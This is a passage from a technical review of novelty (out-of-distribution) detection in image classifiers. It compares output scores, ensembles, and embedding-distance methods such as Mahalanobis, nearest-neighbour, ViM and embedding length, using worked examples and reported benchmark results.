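$$\omega_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_j(d_j)$$

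5. Add up everything that step 4 removed, $\sum_j (1 - \omega_j) f_j(x)$, and use the sum as the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all $K + 1$ logits. Reject the photograph if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The algorithm printed in the paper has $1 - F_j$ in place of $F_j$ in step 4, which would penalise the photographs closest to the average. The paper's description of the method implies the direction given here, as does the restatement in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018). Among later versions, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) describes the averages as averages of deep features rather than logits, while *Advanced Vision Transformers and Open-Set Learning for Robust Mosquito Classification* (2024) keeps the logits but uses $1 - F_j(d_j)$ as the score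 for each class.

In the two-dimensional example, the average cat has logits (4, 0, −2). The dog's logits are 1.1 from that point and 5.0 from the average truck. The logits of the cat on the truck are 3.3 from both averages. If the fitted curves give outlier probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 0.9 at these three distances, and $\alpha$ is 3, the dog's cat logit drops from 4 to 3.73, its truck logit drops from 1 to 0.67, and "unknown" gets a logit of 0.6. OpenMax then labels the dog "cat" with 92% probability, even though the dog is novel. For the cat on the truck, with "cat" ranked first in the tie, the logits become 1.2 for cat, 2.1 for truck and 2.7 for "unknown". OpenMax gives "unknown" the highest probability, 56%, and so rejects the photograph even though both objects in it belong to known classes.

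The paper reports similar behaviour on real photographs. OpenMax often rejected known images that contained several objects, such as a lizard with a jeep. It was unlikely to reject unseen classes that were close variants of known ones, such as another type of shark. Step 6 keeps a threshold on the probability for this reason.

The paper's main test used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 50,000 photographs of known classes, 15,000 of unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are synthetic patterns made to get high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than top probability with its best threshold. OpenMax did especially well on the fooling images, so this result overstates its value for ordinary unseen objects. On the unseen classes used by Roady and colleagues, OpenMax had a lower AUROC than top probability on ImageNet (0.741 against 0.785)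 and a higher one on Places (0.625 against 0.589).

The OpenMax paper proves that the method limits open space risk, but Roady and colleagues explain why this theoretical advantage may matter little in practice. When they plotted a small network's embeddings, most unfamiliar images were near the origin, and few fell in the infinite outer regions that OpenMax closes off.

### Better classifiers are usually better detectors

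In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence in favour of output scores. They found that more accurate classifiers are better at noticing new classes, though one might expect them to be worse because they fit the old classes so closely.

They first trained a small network on the field's standard benchmarks with three methods, one ordinary and two designed for open-set recognition, and repeated the training on five different splits into known and unseen classes. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unseen ones had a correlation of 0.95. The correlation is this high partly because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy both to classify and to tell from new digits.

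A second experiment avoids this problem by using only Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones. Vaze and colleagues improved an ordinary classifier in stages by training it for longer, altering the training images in more varied ways, and softening the target labels. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 0.696 to 0.830. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the training recipes was 0.93.

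This result also changed how earlier progress could be interpreted. Papers on open-set recognition had been reporting an AUROC of 0.577 for top probability on this benchmark, but that figure came from a network trained for only 30 passes through the data. On average across six benchmarks, the maximum logit of a well-trained classifier performed about as well as the best specialised method, even when that method was given the same training improvements.

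Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. One concerns calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. With unlimited data, the usual training loss leads to perfect calibration, so a better classifier's low confidence should be more informative. But this theory covers only inputs from the known classes, not new types of object.

The other explanation is based on the average length of embeddings, which they tracked during training. Known and unseen classes started out about equal, then the embeddings of known classes grew much longer. Training lengthens the embedding of a photograph that the network classifies correctly, because this reduces the loss, but a shorter embedding gives a lower loss when the photograph is hard to classify, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If the network treats unseen objects like difficult known ones, their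 embeddings end up near the origin, and more so in a stronger network.

To test larger networks, they took classifiers of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes and used the tree of categories in the full ImageNet collection to pick unseen classes. They chose 1,000 "hard" classes, close in meaning to the known ones, and 1,000 "easy" classes further away. Across different types of network, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard classes and 0.63 on the easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both.

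These ImageNet classes are part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark, which also covers birds, cars and aircraft. Photographs of an unseen bird species differ from those of known species mainly in the species itself, whereas a detector tested on separating vehicles from bees may score well by using differences in background or colour. For the birds, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape, to measure how similar each unseen species was to the known ones. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on the easy species, which were the least similar, and 0.793 on the others. On ImageNet its detection was mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.787 and 0.728, even though the classifier was 79% accurate.

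Other studies support the general trend but find limits to it. Roady and colleagues had noticed that thresholds on the output seemed to work better in more accurate networks. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against the AUROC of top probability for 54 ImageNet models and found a nearly linear relationship at low and medium accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the AUROC on unseen ImageNet classes varied more and depended more on the data used for earlier training. The best models had seen the supposedly unseen classes, with labels, before their final training on the 1,000 known ones. Their AUROC rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed. Vaze and colleagues had noted the same contamination in one of their networks. Accuracy is therefore reasonable for comparing similar networks but a poor guide to choosing among the best models available.

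### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues object to using output scores to detect novelty at all. A classifier's confidence indicates which of the known labels fits, but a novelty detector has to determine whether any of them does. Confidence can be low for a photograph of known objects that fits two labels equally well, like the cat on the truck, and high for a novel photograph that fits a wrong label very well, like the first dog.

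To test for the first kind of error, they used human annotations to identify ImageNet photographs that show objects from more than one class. These photographs come from the same distribution as the training data. Across five networks, the scores barely separated them from photographs of unseen classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

For the second kind, they trained a small network on automobiles and trucks. It labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks, with confidence scores distributed almost as they were for real trucks. The striped textures that fooled ImageNet networks in the previous section are a similar case at larger scale. The detectors based on top probability, maximum logit, entropy and energy all performed at about chance on these textures, so changing the output score did not help.

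They then measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on three sets of unfamiliar images: unseen ImageNet classes, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. The average was 66.5% for top probability and above 60% for each of the other scores. Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the scores are better than chance, but most of the unfamiliar images still pass as known at this threshold. The largest model, trained on images collected from across the internet, missed 56% of the images from unseen ImageNet classes with top probability and 45% with maximum logit.

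The results were worse for language. BART, a language model, had learned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 96% accuracy. On sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, which consists of image captions, FPR95 was at least 95% for every score, which is no better than random guessing. However, SNLI is a limited test of novelty detection because it uses the same three labels, so a classifier that continues to label its captions may be working as intended. A third dataset, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia and is closer to a real test of novelty. The paper reports its FPR95 inconsistently, as 83% to 88% in the table and more than 92% in the text.

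### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

If one network cannot tell an ambiguous photograph from an unfamiliar one, several networks might. An ensemble is a set of networks that differ in their random starting points and sometimes in their training samples. To use one as a detector, a user averages the networks' probabilities and splits the entropy of the average into two parts:

$$H\big(\text{average } p\big) = \text{average } H(p) + \text{disagreement}$$

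The first term on the right measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose two networks both give the cat on the truck 50% for "cat" and 50% for "truck". The entropy of the average is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. Now suppose that for a dog, one network gives 95% to "cat" and 5% to "truck", and the other does the reverse. The average is again 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69, but only 0.20 of it is aleatoric and 0.49 is disagreement. A detector that uses only the disagreement would flag the dog and accept the cat on the truck.

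A Bayesian last layer is meant to achieve the same effect with one encoder. It replaces the single weight vector for each class with a probability distribution over weight vectors, called the posterior, which is wide where the training data do little to constrain the weights. The Laplace approximation, a common shortcut, approximates the posterior with a bell curve centred on the weights from ordinary training. The classifier then averages its predictions over many possible weights.

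Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is also the wrong kind, because it shrinks as known data accumulate. If a model were trained on unlimited photographs of cats, trucks and airplanes, its posterior would narrow to a single set of weights, and its epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero everywhere, including on dogs, even though dogs would be just as novel as before. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian last layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks on top of a fixed ImageNet encoder. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to that of an ordinary last layer.

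The argument is sound for a last layer on a fixed encoder if the known photographs vary enough to determine all the weights. It is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks. Unlimited photographs of cats, trucks and airplanes determine what a network should output for those classes, but two networks could agree on all of them and still disagree about dogs. Whether they disagree depends on how similar their learned features are. If fur is the easiest way to recognise a cat, every network in the ensemble may rely on it, in which case they will all confidently label a dog "cat".

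Measured gains from ensembles are modest. When Vaze and colleagues combined five networks on Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.830 to 0.840 and accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The results of Lang and colleagues, described in the previous section, were mixed.

### What a defender can reply

Uncertainty about the label is different from novelty, but it can be evidence of novelty. Experiments by Vaze and colleagues show that the two usually occur together and that ordinary improvements in training make this evidence better. The tests with ambiguous photographs and striped textures prove that errors will occur, but they use deliberately chosen hard cases, and the error rate in use depends on how common such inputs are. The average FPR95 of 66.5%, however, doesn't come from hand-picked cases.

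The false alarms may also be useful. Someone who wants to avoid wrong labels would probably want to check the photograph of the cat on the truck, since the classifier is equally likely to choose either label. A score that flags both ambiguous and novel photographs suits that purpose. It is much less useful to a biologist looking for new species, who would have to sort through all the ambiguous photographs of known species.

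Maximum logit and energy depend on the length of the embedding as well as on uncertainty about the label. In the table, this helps with the shorter dog embedding but isn't enough for the striped textures.

None of these replies helps with a dog whose embedding lies among those of the cats. Every score in this section is computed from the logits, which are computed from the embedding, so a dog and a cat with the same embedding get the same score. Even a dog whose embedding differs from every cat's can have the same logits as a cat, if it differs only in a direction that doesn't affect the logits. A detector that works on the embedding itself could still find that dog.

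## Distance between embeddings as a sign of novelty

Distance-based detectors skip the linear layer and compare a new photograph's embedding with the embeddings of the training photographs. They need the training embeddings, or statistics computed from them, and how well they work depends on how the known classes are arranged in the embedding space.

### Distance to a class mean

The simplest detector averages the training embeddings of each known class $k$ to get a mean $\mu_k$. It then scores a new photograph by its ordinary (Euclidean) distance to the nearest mean:

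$$s(x) = \min_k \|e(x) - \mu_k\|$$

Measuring the distance from an input's embedding to each class mean takes little memory or compute, since the detector stores one vector per class and makes one comparison per class. The method assumes that all the classes form round clusters of about the same size, because it treats a given distance as equally strong evidence of novelty in every direction and around every mean.

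Real clusters may spread widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring each direction in units of the cluster's own spread. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Compute the mean $\mu_k$ of each class.
2. Subtract from each of the $N$ training embeddings the mean of its class $y_i$, and pool the differences into one covariance matrix, which all the classes share:

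$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \big(e(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big)\big(e(x_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big)^\top$$

3. Score a new photograph by its distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_k \sqrt{\big(e(x) - \mu_k\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(e(x) - \mu_k\big)}$$

Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the order of the scores.

Suppose the cats have mean (2, 0), with a variance of 1 horizontally and 0.04 vertically. The standard deviations are the square roots, 1 and 0.2. A dog at (2, 0.5) is 0.5 units from the mean, all of it vertical, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. An unusual cat at (3.5, 0) is 1.5 units away horizontally, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.5 / 1 = 1.5. The last column of the table swaps the two variances.

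| Photograph | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis, variances 1 and 0.04 | Mahalanobis, variances 0.04 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Unusual cat | (3.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The cat looks more novel than the dog by Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance correctly reverses the order, but after the swap it makes the same mistake as the Euclidean distance, by a wider margin. The covariance matrix describes how known photographs vary, so the Mahalanobis distance works when new classes differ from the known ones in directions where the known ones vary little. The training data doesn't guarantee this.

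### High dimensions and poor covariance estimates

The classes share one covariance matrix mainly because a single class rarely has enough photographs to estimate its own. A ResNet-50 produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers, and ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class. A covariance matrix computed from 1,300 points in 2,048 dimensions has zero variance in many directions, so it has no inverse. Pooling all 1.28 million photographs avoids that problem, but it assumes that the clusters for cats, trucks and airplanes have the same shape.

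A pooled matrix can still cause trouble. Let $v_j$ be its eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions in which the pooled differences vary independently, and let $\lambda_j$ be the variance in each direction. The squared distance is then a sum over directions:

$$d_k^2(x) = \sum_j \frac{\big(v_j \cdot (e(x) - \mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Dividing by a tiny $\lambda_j$ magnifies small deviations from the mean. In a direction where the estimated variance is 0.0001, a cat whose embedding is 0.05 from the mean gets a distance of 5, twice the dog's 2.5. If the true variance is four times the estimate, deviations of that size are fairly common.

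Bolluyt and Comaniciu expected this to matter most when the encoder is a large general-purpose model not trained on the known classes, since those classes may then use only a small part of the embedding space. They therefore drop the directions with the least variance, keeping enough of the others to account for 95% of the variance, or 99% if the variance falls off quickly. They tested three encoders of the CLIP type, which learn to match images with captions, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of breast cancer images. The cancer images were almost entirely unfamiliar to the encoders, which labelled them from captions with only 22% to 32% accuracy even though there were just three classes. Across near and far novelty, the Mahalanobis distance over the remaining directions detected novelty better than both the Euclidean and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 cases.

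High dimension can also make distance a weaker sign of novelty, even with a perfect covariance matrix. Suppose that cats follow a normal distribution and that dogs vary just as cats do, except that their mean is 2.5 standard deviations away in a single direction. Each direction adds 1, on average, to a cat's squared distance. In two dimensions, a typical cat has a squared distance of about 2, the offset adds 6.25 to a typical dog's, and the AUROC is 0.90. In 512 dimensions, a typical cat has a squared distance of 512, give or take 32, so the extra 6.25 is small compared with the variation among cats. The AUROC falls to about 0.55, although the difference between dogs and cats has not changed. This may help to explain the near-chance result that Li and colleagues got for their real dogs.

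Jie Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 to remove some of this background. It fits one more normal distribution to all the training embeddings together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the squared distance to its mean:

$$s(x) = \min_k d_k^2(x) - d_0^2(x)$$

Here $d_0$ uses the overall mean and the overall covariance. In a direction where all the known classes have the same mean, the spread around the class means equals the spread around the overall mean, so the two terms cancel. After the covariance rescales the space, at most $K - 1$ directions affect the difference when there are $K$ classes. For cats, trucks and airplanes, that is at most two of the 512 directions.

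In the example above, the subtraction would therefore remove most of the noise. It would also remove the dogs' offset if cats, trucks and airplanes all have the same mean in that direction. With three classes, the relative distance has the same blind spot as the softmax probabilities, which also respond to only two directions. This limit is much less restrictive with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Scaling embeddings to unit length

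Many detectors first divide each embedding by its length, which moves it onto a sphere of radius 1:

$$z(x) = \frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|}$$

Scaling embeddings to unit length keeps only their direction. The squared Euclidean distance between two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order.

In the example, normalisation moves both the cats' mean (2, 0) and the unusual cat at (3.5, 0) to (1, 0), so the distance between them drops to zero. The dog at (2, 0.5) moves to (0.97, 0.24), which is 0.24 from the mean. The dog is now correctly placed farther from the mean than the unusual cat, without the use of a covariance matrix. But a novel object at (0.2, 0) also moves to (1, 0), so it can't be distinguished from a typical cat. Unseen objects tend to have short embeddings, so normalisation discards a useful signal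 by removing length.

Normalising embeddings can be worthwhile even though it discards their lengths. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Mueller and Hein normalised every embedding before computing the means and the covariance. According to Pasarkar and Dieng's *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), this made detection more reliable across different network designs. A likely reason is that photographs of one class differ a lot in embedding length, which stretches each cluster along the line from the origin through its mean. The cats stretch horizontally, but trucks with a mean of (0, 2) would stretch vertically, with a variance of 0.04 horizontally and 1 vertically. Averaging the two classes' covariance matrices gives a variance of 0.52 in both directions, which fits neither class. The dog's distance becomes 0.69 and the unusual cat's 2.08, so the cat again wrongly appears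 more novel than the dog. Normalisation removes the stretching before the classes are pooled.

### Distance to individual training examples

A detector can avoid class means and covariance altogether by comparing a photograph with single training examples. Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2022. It normalises the embeddings and takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding, $z_{(k)}$, as the novelty score:

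$$s(x) = \|z(x) - z_{(k)}\|$$

The clusters can have any shape, and the detector doesn't need labels. $k$ determines how rare a known type can be before the detector flags it. If the training set contains two hairless cats, a new hairless cat's $k$-th nearest neighbour is close for $k = 1$ or 2 but probably not for $k = 20$. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) instead averages the distances to the 20 or 50 nearest neighbours, and this average depends less on any one neighbour.

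The method needs more memory and computation than using class means because it must store the embeddings of the whole training set and search them for every new photograph. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, the stored embeddings take up about 10 gigabytes.

Yu and colleagues score novelty as 1 minus the input's highest cosine similarity to any training embedding, which is nearest-neighbour scoring with one neighbour. A single odd or mislabelled training photograph can therefore make a similar novel object look familiar.

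Nearest-neighbour distance assumes that the same gap means the same thing everywhere. Suppose neighbouring cats are 0.1 apart and neighbouring trucks are 1 apart. A new photograph 0.5 from its nearest neighbours is then suspicious among the cats and ordinary among the trucks, but its score is 0.5 either way. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around the new point with the density around its neighbours. Let $r_k(o)$ be the distance from a training point $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The procedure is:

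1. Find the $k$ nearest training points to $x$.
2. For each neighbour $o$, take the larger of $r_k(o)$ and the distance from $x$ to $o$. Average these values and invert the result to get the local density $\rho(x)$.
3. Divide the neighbours' average density by that of $x$:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o} \rho(o)}{\rho(x)}$$

Among the cats, the new photograph has a density of 2 and its neighbours have a density of 10, so the factor is 5. Among the trucks, step 2 replaces 0.5 with 1, so both densities are 1 and the factor is 1, which means the photograph is in no sparser a region than its neighbours. The search takes about as much computation as it does for nearest-neighbour distance. However, the correction can cause the method to miss a novel object that lands in a loose cluster, because the object's neighbours also have low density.

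An isolation forest computes no distances, but it relies on the same idea that novel objects lie apart. It grows many random trees. Each tree takes a small sample of the training embeddings, picks one coordinate at random, cuts the sample at a random value, and repeats the process on each part. Points in sparse regions end up alone after few cuts. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate $x$, and $c(n)$ is the average expected for a sample of $n$ points, the score is

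$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

Yu and colleagues grew 100 trees on at most 256 embeddings each. For samples of this size, the usual implementation limits each path to eight cuts, so scoring an embedding takes at most 800 comparisons however large the training set is. This makes scoring very fast, but each path uses at most eight of the embedding's coordinates. A dog whose embedding differs from those of cats in only one of 512 coordinates, or slightly in many of them, will usually go undetected.

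### Embedding length, and distance combined with logits

The length of an embedding can serve as a novelty score by itself, $s(x) = -\|e(x)\|$. This score takes almost no computation and needs no training embeddings. It relies on the encoder giving known objects longer embeddings than new ones. Dietterich and Guyer observed this pattern in image classifiers, as did Vaze and colleagues.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the embedding with the logits. Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It works as follows:

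1. Find the directions in which the training embeddings vary most.
2. For a new photograph, measure the part of the embedding that lies outside those directions. The length of this part is the residual, $r(x)$.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the training photographs' average residual matches their average maximum logit.
4. Use $\alpha\, r(x)$ as the logit of an extra class, apply softmax, and take the extra class's probability as the novelty score.

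Ranking photographs by this probability is the same as ranking them by $\alpha\, r(x) + E(x)$, where $E(x)$ is the energy from the previous section. ViM therefore adds to the energy a penalty for lying outside the part of the space that known photographs use. Suppose the training photographs have an average residual of 0.5 and an average maximum logit of 4, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 8. An average cat with an energy of −4.02 and a residual of 0.5 gets a probability of 0.50. The dog has almost the same energy, −4.05, but if its residual is 0.8, its probability is 0.91.

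ViM looks for novelty in low-variance directions, roughly those that Bolluyt and Comaniciu discard as noise. The two methods conflict only partly, because ViM measures the residual in its original units and never divides by a tiny variance. But the reduced Mahalanobis distance can't detect a new class that shows up only in directions in which known photographs barely vary.

### Comparisons on image classifiers

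Pasarkar and Dieng compared several of these scores on the same embeddings and introduced the Vendi Novelty Score (VNS), which measures how much a new embedding would add to the diversity of each known class. To make VNS fast to compute, they store only the main direction of each class and how strongly the class's embeddings concentrate along it. The score depends on the angle between the new embedding and each class's main direction, weighted by the classifier's probability for that class. The method can also subtract a similar term for the whole training set.

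The table gives FPR95 in percent; lower is better. The ImageNet columns show averages over three networks. Vaze and colleagues chose the "hard classes" for their closeness to the known classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10, average | ImageNet, hard classes | ImageNet, textures | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 37.0 | 80.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 27.5 | 88.5 | 27.5 | 53.3 |
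| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 28.5 | 83.2 | 41.6 | 45.1 |
| VNS | 26.9 | 76.1 | 30.3 | 39.0 |

Nearest-neighbour distance missed fewer than half as many textures as top probability did, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that stripes barely affect the logits. On the hard classes it was worse than top probability, with an AUROC of 0.575 against 0.709. This is probably because textures land far from all the training embeddings, whereas a new kind of object that resembles a known one lands among them, so its distance to its neighbours is a weak sign of novelty. Averaging over several test sets can completely hide this difference.

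Much of VNS's lead over the Mahalanobis score comes from its use of the logits. When Pasarkar and Dieng weighted the Mahalanobis distances by class probability, as VNS does, the average AUROC on the three ImageNet networks rose from 0.868 to 0.883, compared with 0.885 for VNS. The weighted Mahalanobis score beat VNS on one of the three networks. Combining distance with the classifier's output seems to matter more than the choice of distance.

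They also report that the relative Mahalanobis method took 65 milliseconds per image on a ResNet-50 and VNS took 0.8, including the time to run the network. They attribute the longer time to a matrix multiplication for every class, or about 4 billion multiplications per image. When the classes share a covariance, a program can avoid most of that work by rescaling the embedding once and then computing ordinary distances to rescaled means, which takes about 6 million multiplications.

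### How training shapes the distances

Ordinary training rewards correct probabilities, and useful distances between embeddings are at best a by-product. Metric learning trains the distances directly. Masana and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which takes two photographs at a time. If $D$ is the distance between their embeddings, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} D^2 & \text{same class} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} \max(0,\, m - D)^2 & \text{different classes} \end{cases}$$

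The margin $m$ was 10 in their main experiments. If the embeddings of a cat and a truck are 3 units apart, the loss is 24.5 and training pushes them further apart. At 10 units or more, the loss is zero. The network has no softmax, so it doesn't have to divide a dog's probability among the known classes. But the training pairs contain only known classes, so the loss doesn't determine where dogs should go. That would explain why the unseen digits in their small experiment still landed close to the known clusters.

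Other methods train the network to place embeddings on a sphere, so that only their direction matters. CIDER gives each class one reference point, or prototype, and PALM gives each class six. Both methods pull the embedding of each photograph towards the prototypes of its own class and push the prototypes of different classes apart. This leaves gaps on the sphere where the embeddings of unfamiliar objects may fall.

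Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, argue for a curved space instead. They use the Poincaré ball, which contains all points less than 1 unit from the centre, with the distance

$$d(x, y) = \cosh^{-1}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\|x - y\|^2}{(1 - \|x\|^2)(1 - \|y\|^2)}\right)$$

Distances in the ball grow quickly towards the edge. The points (0, 0) and (0.1, 0) are 0.20 apart, but (0.85, 0) and (0.95, 0) are 1.15 apart. The extra room near the edge suits a tree of classes, which has many more leaves than branches. Kasarla and colleagues first place the known classes near the edge and broader categories nearer the centre, so that distances in the ball match distances in the tree. With these points fixed, they train the encoder using a softmax over negative distances. An object at the centre is equally far from all the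 classes at the same level of the tree, so the softmax gives those classes equal probabilities. This makes the centre a natural place for objects that belong to none of the known classes.

On CIFAR-100, this training lowered FPR95 for all 13 scores tested, including from 58% to 49% for top probability and from 48% to 44% for nearest-neighbour distance. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FPR95 improved for most scores but worsened from 37% to 46% for nearest-neighbour distance. The gains were also smaller for near novelty, where AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell slightly for five of the 13 scores.

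The curved distance explains only part of the improvement. Kasarla and colleagues computed the embedding-based scores from the ordinary embeddings, before mapping them into the ball, so the nearest-neighbour results reflect a change in training, not in how the detector measures distance. The method also uses a family tree of the classes, which the ordinary classifier does not. Without the tree, the curved space still improved FPR95 for four of the five scores and AUROC for three. On CIFAR-100 with nearest-neighbour distance, the full method had an FPR95 of 36%, compared with 38% for PALM and 43% for CIDER, which are both spherical methods. On near novelty it was level with PALM.

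Embeddings of the same class can also move closer together without any special loss. For a fixed linear layer, the ordinary training loss is a convex function of the embedding, so replacing all the cats' embeddings with their average never raises the cats' average loss. When training continues long after the network labels every training photograph correctly, the embeddings of each class tend to shrink towards their mean, and the class means tend to spread out evenly. Researchers call this neural collapse.

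Collapse can help a distance-based detector. If the cats' standard deviation falls to 0.1 in both directions and the dog stays at (2, 0.5), the dog's Mahalanobis distance rises from 2.5 to 5. But the encoder may also move the dog closer to the cats, since training that removes differences between cats can remove the features that distinguish dogs. New photographs of cats also tend to spread more widely than the training photographs, so a covariance matrix from the training set makes their distances too large. Fully collapsed classes also occupy only $K - 1$ directions, which brings back the problem of dividing by variances near zero.

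Pasarkar and Dieng note that detectors built on neural collapse can do worse on ordinary classifiers that never reach neural collapse. One such detector, NCI, had the lowest average FPR95 of the methods they tested on CIFAR-100, at 52%, but on CIFAR-10 it was barely better than top probability.

### Embedding length in crystals and in photographs

The importance of training is clearest in two recent studies that reached opposite results with the same simple score, embedding length.

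MOOD tests novelty detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals. These networks represent a crystal as atoms joined by bonds and output a number, such as a refractive index, instead of a class. Yu and colleagues trained four network designs on five properties, each time leaving out one group of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals. They then tried to detect the omitted group from the embeddings, using 15 detectors in 264 settings, with almost no success.

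| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Embedding length | 0.500 |
| Isolation forest | 0.502 |
| ViM, residual only | 0.509 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k = 20$ | 0.512 |
| Mahalanobis distance to fitted clusters | 0.513 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.526 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.531 |

To test whether the embeddings contained the information, Yu and colleagues trained two more classifiers, called probes, on examples labelled as known or left out. A detector in actual use can't be trained this way because it has no examples of what is new. For bulk modulus, formation energy and vibration frequency, even the probes performed at chance. For refractive index and shear modulus, the simpler probe averaged 0.60, while the 15 detectors averaged 0.52. Yu and colleagues conclude that the detectors missed a signal that was present. This slightly overstates the probe's advantage, since cosine similarity alone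 reached 0.57 and 0.56 on those two properties.

Their explanation for the missing information matches the earlier argument about features that training never rewarded. A network can predict bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, from coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, so training doesn't reward it for keeping the details that identify a nitride. On the three properties where the probes failed, they failed even when the left-out materials clearly differed in chemical composition.

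In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's predictions for the left-out materials were at least as accurate as for the known ones. In the other 153, detection was better where the predictions were worse. A doubling of the error went with an AUROC about 0.18 higher for cosine similarity, though with a lot of scatter.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, had much more success with embedding length. They used LeJEPA, which trains an image encoder without labels. It crops and recolours each photograph to make several views, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. A second term in the loss pushes the embeddings as a whole towards a standard normal distribution, which keeps them from all collapsing to one point.

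Das and Chaudhari replaced that second term with one that fixes the distribution of lengths and spreads the directions evenly over the sphere. They show that if all the views of photograph $i$ have the same length $\rho_i$, the term that pulls views together is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. Suppose two photographs have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the lengths available are 1 and 2. Giving the short embedding to the photograph with more disagreement makes the sum 2² × 1 + 1² × 4 = 8. The opposite assignment makes it 17. Training therefore gives short embeddings to photographs whose views disagree, and Das and Chaudhari expected images unlike the training data to be among them.

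One paper tests for novelty by comparing the length of an image's embedding with the distribution of lengths that training aimed for. With 256 dimensions, this is the chi distribution with 256 degrees of freedom, which is centred near 16 and has 5% of its values below about 14.8. The paper argues that the test needs no calibration set because this distribution is known before training begins. With ImageNet photographs as the known data, the AUROC was 0.80 for galaxies, 0.82 for chest X-rays, 0.91 for abdominal scans and 0.95 for retina images. For ImageNet photographs with their contrast halved, it was 0.50, no better than chance, probably because training had taught the encoder to ignore contrast.

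These figures support using embedding length as a novelty score, but they don't establish that it works without calibration. AUROC doesn't measure whether a cut-off at 14.8 flags 5% of known photographs. Training also controls the embedding lengths of cropped and recoloured views, and those of complete photographs might be distributed somewhat differently.

The two studies' results most plausibly differ because the networks were trained differently. Das and Chaudhari used a loss that gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings. Training a network to predict a crystal's refractive index does not reward a similar ordering. Yu and colleagues also counted short embeddings as familiar, the opposite of the usual convention, but reversing the score would leave an average of 0.500 unchanged.

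The test inputs differed too. Galaxy images are very different from ordinary photographs, while the left-out crystals came from the same datasets as the known ones. Das and Chaudhari didn't test unseen classes of everyday objects, and neither study trained the same network both ways, so the effect of training can only be inferred.

Embedding length, like the confidence scores, can also be low for familiar objects as well as new ones. Das and Chaudhari found that views disagree most when an object is small, partly hidden or surrounded by other things, so a cat sitting on a truck would probably get a short embedding. Length is still a good guide to whether a label is right. When they kept only the 10% of ImageNet photographs with the longest embeddings, a classifier's accuracy rose from 77% to 92%.

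## When distance fails to separate unseen classes from known ones

A distance-based detector can miss a new object for two reasons. The encoder may give it the same embedding as a known object, in which case no calculation on the embedding can tell them apart. Or its embedding may differ from the known ones in directions that the distance gives little weight. Li and colleagues measured both kinds of error in ImageNet classifiers and concluded that a better distance formula cannot fix either.

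### What a distance measures

Their argument has five steps:

1. A distance measures whether an input's embedding is unusual among the training embeddings.
2. A user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, such as photographs of dogs.
3. Training rewards only the features that separate the known classes. Inputs from another distribution can therefore have ordinary embeddings.
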